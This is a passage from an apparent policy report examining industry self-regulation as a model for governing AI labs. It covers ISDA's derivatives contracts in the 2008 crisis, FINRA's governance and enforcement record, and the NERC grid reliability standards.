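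The government's gain on AIG is evidence against the simple account that taxpayers paid for the dealers' mistakes. AIG's shareholders paid, because they lost most of the company to the government. But the gain doesn't show that the government was paid enough for the risk, since an insurer that charges too little for fire cover still makes money if there is no fire. Shortly before the final sale, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the aid to AIG would cost $14 billion. CRFB's *Treasury Sells Remaining Shares in AIG*, from a Washington budget research group, explains that the office has to count the return a private investor would have required for taking the same risk.

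The public also suffered losses that don't appear in the bailout accounts. The Commission reported that about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure. Derivatives caused only some of those foreclosures, and no one has worked out how many.

### What Lehman's creditors lost

Lehman got no rescue. Fleming and Sarkar (2014), in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, describe a bankruptcy with 209 registered subsidiaries, more than $1 trillion of creditors' claims in the United States alone and proceedings in over eighty jurisdictions. A month before the collapse, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

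Counterparties ended roughly four fifths of Lehman's derivatives contracts within about two months of its bankruptcy filing. The parent company had guaranteed its subsidiaries' trades, so its filing counted as a default under their contracts too. The automatic stay, which normally stops creditors from acting against a bankrupt company, did not apply to derivatives.

Ending a contract costs the failed firm money even when the contract is fairly priced. Suppose Lehman had made two opposite swaps, so that one customer owed it 50 and it owed the other customer 50. When Lehman fails, each customer settles at the price of replacing its swap with another dealer, who takes a margin of 2. The first customer now owes Lehman only 48 and Lehman owes the second 52, so Lehman has a net debt of 4 where it previously had none. Dealers charge wider margins in a panic, and Lehman had hundreds of thousands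 of such trades.

According to Roe and Adams (2014), in *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy*, the mass terminations of Lehman's derivatives destroyed much value that would have gone to its creditors. The portfolio was thought to have a paper profit of more than $20 billion when the firm failed. Roe and Adams want bankruptcy courts to be able to hold such a portfolio together long enough to sell it, in parts if necessary. Alvarez & Marsal, the firm that ran the estate, estimated in late 2008 that an orderly filing could have preserved up to $75 billion. That figure covers the whole business, so it is weak evidence of the loss on derivatives alone.

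It is hard to separate the effects of the contract terms from those of Lehman's own disorder. Fleming and Sarkar think poor planning before the bankruptcy may have reduced the value of the estate substantially and caused many of the later disputes. They put creditors' recovery at 28 per cent, below the historical average for comparable firms.

Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Commission, drew the opposite lesson from Lehman. He wrote in *Dissenting Statement* (2011) that the Commission had found no sign that Lehman's unpaid derivatives obligations caused significant losses to any other firm. If he is right, netting and close-out protected the surviving firms, as ISDA had promised. That protection came partly at the expense of Lehman's other creditors, so the estate's losses also fit what the critics had predicted.

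### Did the dealers' priority make them careless?

The law professor Mark Roe blames the exemptions for encouraging risky lending as well as for the losses at Lehman. In *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* (2011), he argues that a creditor who can close out at once has less reason to care whether its trading partner is sound, so it will lend more, ask fewer questions and accept a riskier partner. The exemptions therefore work as a subsidy for such lending. Roe thinks that if Congress repealed them, dealers would price the risk of each other's failure properly, making another failure like those of AIG and Lehman less likely.

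One reply is that if dealers are paid first, bondholders have more to lose, so they ought to monitor the firm more closely and charge it more for credit. The question is then which group is better at bearing the risk. *Should Derivatives Be Privileged in Bankruptcy?* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2015) models a firm that borrows money and also hedges with derivatives. In the model, giving derivatives priority moves risk onto lenders even though the derivatives market could bear it more cheaply. Priority is therefore worthwhile only if it lets dealers net enough trades against each other to offset that cost. This supports most of Roe's argument in theory, but it leaves open how large the netting benefits are in practice. Between big dealers, they are probably large.

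AIG fits Roe's argument less well than he suggests. For years its customers held no collateral, so they had little to seize if it failed. They seem to have relied on its AAA rating, which is a different kind of carelessness. AIG also never went bankrupt, and its customers recovered in full only because the government rescued it. If they had expected a rescue, they would have been just as careless without the bankruptcy exemptions. We can't tell from 2008 how much of the carelessness came from priority in bankruptcy and how much from the hope of a bailout.

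### Was it the contract or the borrowing?

The Commission approved the report six to four, along party lines. The majority concluded that privately negotiated derivatives "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and it called the 2000 law that freed them from regulation a key turning point. It gave three reasons. Credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities easier to sell. Derivatives also let investors make many separate bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. When the market fell, AIG could not pay, and nobody knew which other firms were exposed to each other.

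In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), answered that derivatives other than credit derivatives played no meaningful part. They blamed the people and firms that used the instruments, saying that managers had bet heavily on housing, held too little capital and depended on short-term loans. They also pointed out that large banks failed in Britain, Germany and Iceland, under different regulators and sometimes stricter rules. Wallison went further, blaming US housing policy for the crisis and calling AIG an outlier.

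Much of the majority's evidence supports the dissenters on borrowing. The majority reported that, by one measure, the five big investment banks had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in asset values could have wiped them out. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns, which nearly failed the following March, had $11.8 billion of equity against $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. These figures do not depend on how swap contracts were worded. The majority also accepted that regulators had the power to demand more capital and chose not to use it.

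The master agreement affected when firms had to pay and who ended up short of money, but it didn't create the losses. When AIG's mortgage bets lost value, the collateral terms meant it needed cash immediately. The termination clauses let counterparties close out Lehman's derivatives portfolio within weeks. Without the collateral terms, AIG would still have lost tens of billions of dollars, though perhaps slowly enough to sell assets first.

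The standard contract is more to blame for what it left out, which was a requirement to post collateral from the first day. That requirement would have made AIG's business unattractive, since even 1 per cent of $400 billion in contracts is $4 billion, more than four times what the unit earned in 2006. A dealers' committee had little reason to write such a rule, because the dealers would have had to post collateral too, and after 2000 no American regulator had clear authority to impose one. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed a general faith in self-regulation for gaps like this. Hennessey and his fellow dissenters rejected "too little regulation" as an explanation of the crisis as a whole, but they agreed that AIG failed partly because of ineffective supervision.

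The bankruptcy exemptions may have increased overnight borrowing, much of which took the form of repurchase agreements. The bankruptcy act of 2005 had widened the exemption for these loans to cover mortgage securities, so lenders could seize and sell the securities at once if the borrower failed. This made them readier to lend and quicker to withdraw. But any such effect on borrowing came through the statute, and repurchase agreements use a different standard contract from ISDA's.

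### Clearing and margin

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which put the swaps market under federal regulators for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. The dealers kept their master agreement, but regulators began setting how much collateral each side must hold, which the agreement had left to negotiation.

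The law first requires firms to put standard swaps through a clearinghouse. When two dealers agree on a trade, the clearinghouse replaces it with two, one with each dealer. If one dealer fails, the clearinghouse still owes the other. It collects collateral from both sides at the start and adjusts it daily, and its members pay into a common fund for losses that the collateral doesn't cover. American regulators began requiring this for common interest rate swaps and some credit default swaps in 2013. European rules followed. The futures industry's trade association set out a timetable for two credit indices, running from clearing firms in 2017 to non-financial firms in 2019 (FIA, 2016).

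Regulators wrote separate margin rules, phased in between 2016 and 2022, for swaps that are too unusual to clear. Dealers and large investors must exchange enough collateral at the outset to cover ten days of losses in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases. A good credit rating does not exempt a firm, so a company like AIG could no longer sell protection on its reputation alone. Most commercial companies that use swaps to hedge are exempt. Firms still needed private contract terms to comply with the public rules, so ISDA wrote new versions of its collateral annex.

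The law professor Squire defends clearing mainly because a clearinghouse can settle with a failed firm's counterparties within days, which frees up cash that others need. Roe replies that clearinghouses have themselves become too big to fail. Their members bear only part of the cost of a clearinghouse's collapse, so they have less reason than the public to keep it safe. Part of the risk that AIG once held is now in a few clearinghouses that governments would almost certainly have to rescue. Unlike AIG, though, clearinghouses hold collateral from the first day.

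### The stay protocol

Dodd-Frank also gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation power to wind up a large failing financial company. Counterparties must wait until the end of the next business day to terminate their contracts, and this stay gives the agency time to move the contracts to a healthy company. European countries adopted similar powers. But many of the biggest contracts crossed borders, and a court in London might not honour an American stay on a contract under English law.

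The regulators solved this by getting the contracts changed. In 2013 American, British, German and Swiss authorities wrote to ISDA asking it to change its documents, and in November 2014 eighteen large banks signed ISDA's Resolution Stay Protocol. Each bank agreed to respect the others' national stays wherever the contract was made. The protocol also limited the clause that had done so much damage at Lehman. If a parent company files for ordinary American bankruptcy, counterparties of its healthy subsidiaries must wait about two days before they can terminate. If the subsidiaries keep paying and a sound company takes over the parent's guarantee, the counterparties can't terminate because of the parent's bankruptcy.

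Investment funds were reluctant to join because a fund manager who gave up a client's legal rights for nothing could be accused of failing the client. In 2017 the Federal Reserve and the other American banking regulators barred the largest American banks, and the American operations of the largest foreign ones, from trading under contracts that lacked the stay terms. Anyone who wanted to deal with those banks then had to accept the terms. ISDA published a new protocol in 2018 so that thousands of firms could each amend their contracts with a single signature.

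Public authorities had decided what the contract must achieve, and ISDA had drafted the words. In 1990, by contrast, Congress agreed to protect whatever termination rights the dealers wrote into their form. Because that protection depended on the contract's terms, regulators were able to shrink the exemption by making the dealers remove rights, without asking Congress to amend the bankruptcy code. Congress left the code's exemptions in place in 2010 and had still not narrowed them by 2025.

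The 2017 rules cover only the largest banks, so Roe's objection still applies to trades between other firms. *Lehman's Derivative Portfolio*, a chapter on the American side of the bankruptcy, argues that contractual workarounds are not enough and that the exemptions make ordinary bankruptcy unworkable for large financial firms.

### Who decides that a default has happened

Every credit default swap depends on whether the borrower has defaulted. Before 2009 the two parties to each contract had to settle that between themselves, so firms with identical contracts could get different answers. A clearinghouse needs a single answer, because it may have bought protection from one member and sold the same protection to another.

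The industry created the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees to decide whether a borrower had defaulted. Each region's committee originally had ten dealers and five investors, and a decision needed twelve of the fifteen votes, so dealers could not decide a question alone. Any four members could force the question to a panel of outside lawyers. Once a committee finds a default, an auction of the borrower's bonds sets a "final price" that everyone uses to settle their contracts. Lehman's bonds had fetched 8.625 cents on the dollar in such an auction in October 2008, so a firm that had sold protection on $10 million of them owed about $9.1 million.

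The committees' rulings are binding, and their members trade in the market they rule on. In March 2012, a committee had to decide whether Greece's debt restructuring counted as a default. It answered no to two early questions, but eight days later, after Greece had forced unwilling bondholders into the deal, it ruled unanimously that the restructuring did count. A court would disqualify a judge who had a financial stake in the verdict, but people with no stake in the market seldom know enough about it. This is a very concentrated form of the difficulty with any industry that writes its own rules.

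ISDA has said it does not control the committees' rules or take part in their decisions. It commissioned a review from the law firm Linklaters and put the firm's proposals out for consultation in May 2024. Linklaters suggested appointing independent members, letting a simple majority send hard questions to an independent panel, and creating a separate body to oversee the rules. Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) describes reducing conflicts of interest as a main aim of the reforms and reports support for most of the proposals.

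So far the changes have been mostly administrative. In July 2025 ISDA published the charter of a new governance committee. Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee* explains that the committee can amend the rules but takes no part in individual rulings. Its 15 to 20 members are senior professionals from banks, investment firms and other organisations who have experience in the $9 trillion market, according to IFR's *ISDA proposes independent committee for CDS panels* (2025). They are independent of the voting committees but not of the industry. In June 2026 ISDA and the governance committee chose S&P Global to run the process, as Mondo Visione reported. The administrator forwards questions, convenes meetings and publishes the results, but has no vote.

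### The exchanges that could not get in

The dealers' control of the final price also brought ISDA into conflict with competition law. Dealers earn money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers of swaps, and an exchange would let those customers trade directly with each other. An exchange needs the final price to settle its contracts, and ISDA owned the rights to that price. The data company Markit owned the main credit indices.

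In July 2013 the European Commission charged ISDA, Markit and 13 banks with keeping Deutsche Börse out of the credit default swap market in 2007 and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange out in 2008, as PYMNTS recounts. It dropped the case against the banks in 2015. That same year, a group of banks, ISDA and Markit agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle a separate lawsuit by American investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

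ISDA and Markit settled the European case in July 2016 by promising to license the final price and the indices to exchanges on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The European Commission (2016) made these promises legally binding without imposing a fine or finding that ISDA and Markit had broken the law. The case therefore doesn't prove that the dealers used their standard to keep rivals out, but it is still the best evidence against former ISDA chairman Mark Brickell's claim that the association never built barriers against newcomers. Stigler would have expected an industry to use whatever control it had over entry, and here that control came from owning a number that every contract needed.

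The commitments were to last ten years, according to Agence Europe's *CDS contracts* (2016), so they were due to expire in 2026. By then S&P Global had absorbed Markit, in a merger completed in 2022, so the company that ISDA chose that June to administer the committees also owns the indices that the European Commission had forced open.

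## FINRA, the self-regulator that AI labs cite as their model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can fine American stockbrokers and bar them from the market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. ISDA has neither power over dealers, and no public agency has to approve its text. The AI companies and US officials who have proposed copying FINRA are drawn to its combination of enforcement powers and public supervision. FINRA and its predecessor have regulated brokers since 1939, so there is a long record of how well this works.

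### How FINRA is built

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares directly with customers and each other instead of on an exchange. The Act let dealers form an association that would discipline its own members under SEC oversight, and in 1939 the industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

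Membership was optional at first, and the SEC ran a separate programme for non-members until 1983, when Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA is the only association of its kind registered with the SEC, so a firm that loses its membership has no other to join.

Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trades. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which weakens its incentive to fine firms for the money. Its staff examine firms' books and customer complaints, visiting riskier firms more often. A firm accused of a breach can settle or go before a hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal the panel's decision to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

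FINRA's board has 22 to 25 governors, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and public governors have the rest. Firms elect seven of the ten industry governors by firm size, with three from small firms, one from mid-size firms and three from large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot take every seat. In July 2026 the board had 12 public governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

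### One rule from draft to approval

FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what brokers may tell the public, and it has generally barred them from projecting how an investment will perform. In 2026 FINRA proposed changing how the rule treats projections. As with any substantial change, its staff wrote the text, its board voted to send it to the SEC, and the SEC published it for comment. On 30 June FINRA answered the comments and amended part of the proposal. The public had until 28 July to comment on the amended version (FINRA, 2026), and the SEC approved it on 15 October.

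FINRA drafted the rule, the reply to its critics and the amendment. The SEC's final review was narrow. By law, the SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities statutes, even if it would have written a different one, and a proposal counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline.

Many rules never go through this process. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists ten actions on FINRA filings between 15 October and 23 November 2026. In six of them, the change took effect as soon as FINRA filed it, though the SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days. Several of the six were technical, such as adjustments for overnight trading. Two of the other four actions were approvals. In a third, on arbitration, the SEC opened formal proceedings to decide whether to approve the change.

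The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, a stronger power that ISDA's regulators never had over the master agreement. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits the rules. The power may still matter, since an industry that expects the agency to step in has a reason to write an acceptable rule first.

### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD owned and regulated, posted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. If dealers never quoted the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would then pay at least $250 in spread, when competition might have brought it down to $125.

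Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. Trading volume and the other usual explanations for wide spreads did not account for this, and they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, they and Jeffrey Harris showed that dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft started using odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads in those shares fell by almost half. If the dealers had each had their own business reasons for avoiding odd eighths, they would have been very unlikely to all start using them on the same day.

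The SEC concluded in an August 1996 report that the NASD had known of evidence by 1990 that dealers were avoiding odd eighths and had not investigated it properly. Traders testified to the SEC that this was the "professional" way to trade and that their seniors had taught it to them. Dealers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment or refusals to trade. Neither the Justice Department nor the SEC found evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

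The dealers also influenced the NASD's disciplinary work. The NASD was lax in enforcing its rules that dealers must honour the prices they post and report trades on time. Meanwhile it put its effort into policing firms whose quick trading through an automatic system for small orders cost the dealers money.

The NASD case is much closer to proven capture than anything in the master agreement's history. The Carpenter-Moss test requires a measure of the public interest, and Congress had supplied one by requiring the NASD to have rules that keep quotations fair. The evidence of influence comes from the supervising agency's investigation, though the NASD settled without admitting the findings. The dealers mainly distorted enforcement. The NASD's rulebook contained a sensible rule on honouring quotes, so reading the rulebook alone would not have revealed the problem.

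The SEC was slow too. A 1963 study for Congress described dealers failing to honour quotes, sharing customers' information and blackballing rivals. Thirty-one years later, two academics used price data to expose the odd-eighths convention.

The SEC censured the NASD and imposed 14 undertakings. The NASD put Nasdaq and its regulator into separate subsidiaries, gave non-industry members a majority on its board and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors, so in this case the firms that gained from the failure eventually paid for it. The separation didn't solve everything. In 2005 the SEC published another critical report, faulting Nasdaq for not passing on what its staff had noticed.

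### Misconduct and missed frauds

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records on a website called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records.

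This study counts settled customer complaints as misconduct, and some firms settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them. The records also leave out misconduct that customers never noticed. The repeat offending is more worrying, because it persists among people whose history FINRA had already published. Disclosure helps customers who look up that history and firms that care about it, but other firms kept hiring these people. In 2021 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that can force firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for future claims.

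FINRA's worst failures involved two frauds that collapsed within a few months of each other. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a fake investment business whose customer accounts supposedly held about $65 billion when it failed in December 2008. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua through an American brokerage that FINRA regulated.

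A special committee set up by FINRA's board reported on the Stanford and Madoff cases in 2009. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources. Its staff stalled over whether Stanford's certificates were securities, and so whether they had jurisdiction. Madoff's fraud was in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, but examiners who visited his brokerage had come across facts they should have asked more about.

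Neither failure looks like capture, and a public agency did no better. The SEC did have authority over Madoff's advisory business. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had investigated without discovering the fraud. The comparison is some defence of self-regulation, but it gives little reason to expect a FINRA-style body to catch a well-hidden danger. Examiners at both organisations mostly checked whether a firm had complied with particular rules, and a firm can comply with many of them while lying about what matters most.

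In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. New disciplinary actions fell 14.4 per cent in 2025, according to the *FINRA Progress Report* (2026) by Ascent RegTech, which sells compliance software. Ascent RegTech reads the drop as a sign of deregulation, though it could also reflect better behaviour by firms. An outside review of the enforcement programme followed in mid-2026. Lawyers told Law360 that its recommendations could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperating.

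### How closely the SEC watches

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered the GAO to audit the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. In the first audit, in 2012, the GAO found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's examination and enforcement work and given little attention to its governance and executive pay. SEC officials said they had put their staff where they saw the most risk. FINRA also had no regular process for checking whether its rules worked, and the GAO told the SEC to encourage one. FINRA began such reviews soon afterwards, and the SEC later formed a dedicated team to oversee FINRA.

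The Nasdaq scandal was a governance problem. Sampling examination files is an understandable choice, but an agency that does so may find individual cases handled badly and still miss why an entire class of cases is never opened.

### Alpine and the limits of private power

FINRA's legality also depends on the SEC's supervision. The US Constitution reserves federal power for public bodies, and under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body may assist an agency only if the agency keeps the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the trade. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, change or reject them.

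Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has tested how far this protects FINRA. In 2019 FINRA accused it of charging unreasonable fees, misusing customers' assets and taking more than $54.5 million, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million and stop these practices. The next year FINRA concluded that Alpine had broken that order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

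Alpine had already sued in October 2022. It argued that if FINRA is private, it holds public power without enough oversight, and if it is part of the government, the president should appoint its leaders.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow win, ruling that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The SEC could already review an expulsion afterwards, but by then the firm would have closed. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) quotes the court as saying this made later review a "largely academic exercise". Expulsion is harder to undo than a fine, because a brokerage that has lost its customers usually can't be revived. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

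The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that the Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition because the case was at too early a stage, but had not defended FINRA's structure. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and held that only an appeals court could hear the eighth, on the right to a jury. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Howell relied on the SEC's "plenary power" to change FINRA's rules and their application to any case. Alpine's lawyer said Alpine would appeal.

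Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other challenges, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", since the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled. Kennedy and Howell can both be right, because Howell's answer was about legal power and Kennedy's complaint is about how much the SEC can learn from that record.

The jury question may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud, and brokers argue that the same rule should apply to FINRA. In 2026 a federal appeals court in Ohio ruled against a firm owner who claimed to be beyond FINRA's reach, but the court raised doubts about trials without juries (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). Another group of brokers sued in Delaware that spring, arguing that a public complaint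 from FINRA can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC has looked at the case (Shumaker, *FINRA Under Fire*, 2026).

### Who repays investors

When a broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), not FINRA, compensates its customers. Congress created SIPC in 1970, and brokers fund it. It replaces missing cash and securities up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash, but it doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in prices. Courts have held that investors cannot sue FINRA for regulating badly.

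Madoff's customers qualified for SIPC coverage, and a court-appointed trustee has since recovered more than $14 billion for them, largely by suing people who had withdrawn more than they put in. The SEC sued to make SIPC cover Stanford's customers too, but lost in 2014 because those customers had received the certificates they paid for, even though they were nearly worthless.

Customers who lose money through bad advice or overcharging usually have to take their broker to arbitration, in a forum that FINRA runs. Customers who win may still not be paid, because the firm may have closed by the time of the award. By one count from lawyers who represent investors, about $62 million in awards from 2013 had gone unpaid. Bressler's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum* explains that in 2026 FINRA asked whether arbitrators should be able to dismiss more claims before a hearing,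 and whether claims over events more than six years old should be barred even if the customer could not have known of them. PIABA (2026), the association of lawyers who represent investors, urged FINRA to reject most of the recommendations it had received.

### The board's public majority

An ordinary trade association can write rules and publish good advice, but a member that dislikes them can resign. A broker cannot leave FINRA and keep dealing with the public, FINRA's examiners can demand to see its books, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had the same legal powers and oversight but was too close to the largest dealers. Its record is the best available evidence of what happens when members control how a self-regulator uses its legal powers. One remedy was to give the board a public majority.

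FINRA now wants to end the public majority on its board. On 2 November 2026, it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board of 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA must apply separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking.

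FINRA argues that the conflict behind the 1996 order disappeared when the NASD sold Nasdaq, that professional staff now decide on enforcement, and that a board with more industry expertise would work better. The first point is good, because FINRA no longer owns a market whose dealers it must police. But in the 1990s dealers also influenced disciplinary and regulatory matters, and FINRA still disciplines the firms that would elect most of the industry governors. No one can say how much of the improvement since 1996 came from the public majority, because the NASD changed its staff, budget and structure at the same time. Thomas, who wants an independent majority on the board of an AI version, thinks the board's make-up is perhaps the most consequential design choice. The SEC took comments on FINRA's proposal until 4 December 2026.

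## Electric grid reliability standards, before and after they became mandatory

FINRA and its predecessor have had legal powers from the start, so their history can't show what a self-regulator would achieve without such powers. The American power industry has regulated itself with and without them. Electric utilities wrote voluntary rules for the grid from 1968, and since 2007 many of the same rules have been binding, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

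### Rules that relied on peer pressure

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail too, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbours. A failure of this kind spread across the northeastern United States in November 1965. In response, the utilities set up the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), on 1 June 1968.

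The council published criteria for running and planning the grid, but nobody enforced them. First and Faugust, lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) that the council depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. The arrangement made some sense, since every utility wanted its neighbours to be careful, and most utilities were regional monopolies that gained little by cutting corners. After a blackout in New York in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose voluntary standards, but NERC notes that the government never did.

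Competition between power companies in the 1990s weakened the peer pressure to follow voluntary standards. In 1997 a panel convened by NERC recommended mandatory standards under federal oversight. NERC then led the drafting of a bill, borrowing heavily from the SEC's supervision of self-regulators such as FINRA's predecessor. Utility associations, large customers and the energy trader Enron supported the text, but Congress passed none of the bills that included it.

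On 14 August 2003 an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators didn't realise that three high-voltage lines had sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Other lines then overloaded. The resulting blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Just afterwards NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or NERC didn't "have the right rules in place", according to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*.

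Investigators for the American and Canadian governments linked at least seven violations of NERC's rules to the 2003 blackout, The Washington Times (2004) reported. They also thought that shutting off 200 megawatts of demand an hour earlier might have stopped it from spreading. A NERC report found that earlier large blackouts had involved the same problems with tree-trimming, operators' tools and training. Because the rules were voluntary, NERC could not fine the Ohio utility FirstEnergy.

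Congress finally adopted NERC's text, almost word for word, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The industry had drafted the law that would regulate it, which invites suspicion of capture, but in doing so it gave up its members' freedom to ignore the rules. The Act did favor utilities in one respect, because it bars standards from requiring companies to build new power plants or lines.

### Who writes a grid standard

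FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in 2006. NERC has an independent board of trustees. Electricity customers fund it through charges on their bills, whereas brokers fund FINRA. NERC delegates most inspections to regional bodies.

Anyone who wants a new standard files a request explaining its purpose. If NERC's standards committee agrees, it appoints a drafting team of industry volunteers, who write a draft, publish it for comment and revise it. The industry and other interested parties then vote on the draft, which needs two thirds of the weighted vote. If it passes, NERC's trustees vote on it and send it to FERC.

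NERC divides voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and gives each segment broadly equal weight so that the most numerous kind of company cannot win by numbers alone. Suppose 50 of 100 transmission owners, 9 of 10 large customers and 7 of 10 generators vote for a draft. Support averages 70 per cent across the three segments, so the draft passes even though only 55 per cent of the voters backed it. Real margins can be narrow. NERC's *Ballot Results* (2011) shows a standard passing with 68.98 per cent after 279 of the 322 eligible voters took part.

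Unlike the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules, FERC can't write a grid standard. It can approve one, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on a standard's effects on competition. It usually approves a standard and orders improvements at the same time, so that a flawed rule applies while NERC works on a better one. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 proposed standards and ordered changes to 56 of those, with more than 330 directives. By First and Faugust's count, FERC had sent back only three standards outright by 2025.

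### The ballot that blocked a federal order

One of the 2007 directives concerned how companies rate the capacity of their equipment. FERC wanted owners of critical facilities to identify the component that limited each facility and work out how much more power the facility could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this was commercial information with no bearing on reliability. FERC rejected the objection, and nobody asked it to reconsider.

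A drafting team put the requirement into a revised standard, which won 70.01 per cent support in a first ballot in November 2008. Because some opponents had given reasons, NERC's rules required a second ballot, and in December support fell to 57.37 per cent. The project ended, and NERC's committee began again with a draft that left out the disputed requirement.

In 2010, FERC objected that just over a third of the voters could in effect veto a federal directive, and that a volunteer team could do the same by ignoring the directive in its draft. FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* gave NERC 90 days to propose a remedy. FERC had no power to write the standard itself, but the statute let it change NERC's procedures.

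NERC and the trade associations protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC could find an equally effective alternative but could not do nothing. Both sides had fair complaints about the workload. NERC had dealt with only about 15 per cent of the 2007 directives in three years, and companies said the drafting teams were taking their engineers away from regular jobs. In *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a former FERC general counsel described the reliability programme as "at a crossroads".

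In 2011 FERC approved Section 321, a rule that lets NERC's trustees intervene when the normal process fails to address a FERC directive. They can send the draft back with instructions, hold a technical conference followed by a ballot that needs only 60 per cent approval, or have a draft written without the industry's consent. The trustees first invoked the rule in 2024, over a standard for solar, wind and battery equipment, and a revised draft passed the ballot after the conference.

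### Eight years of winter guidance

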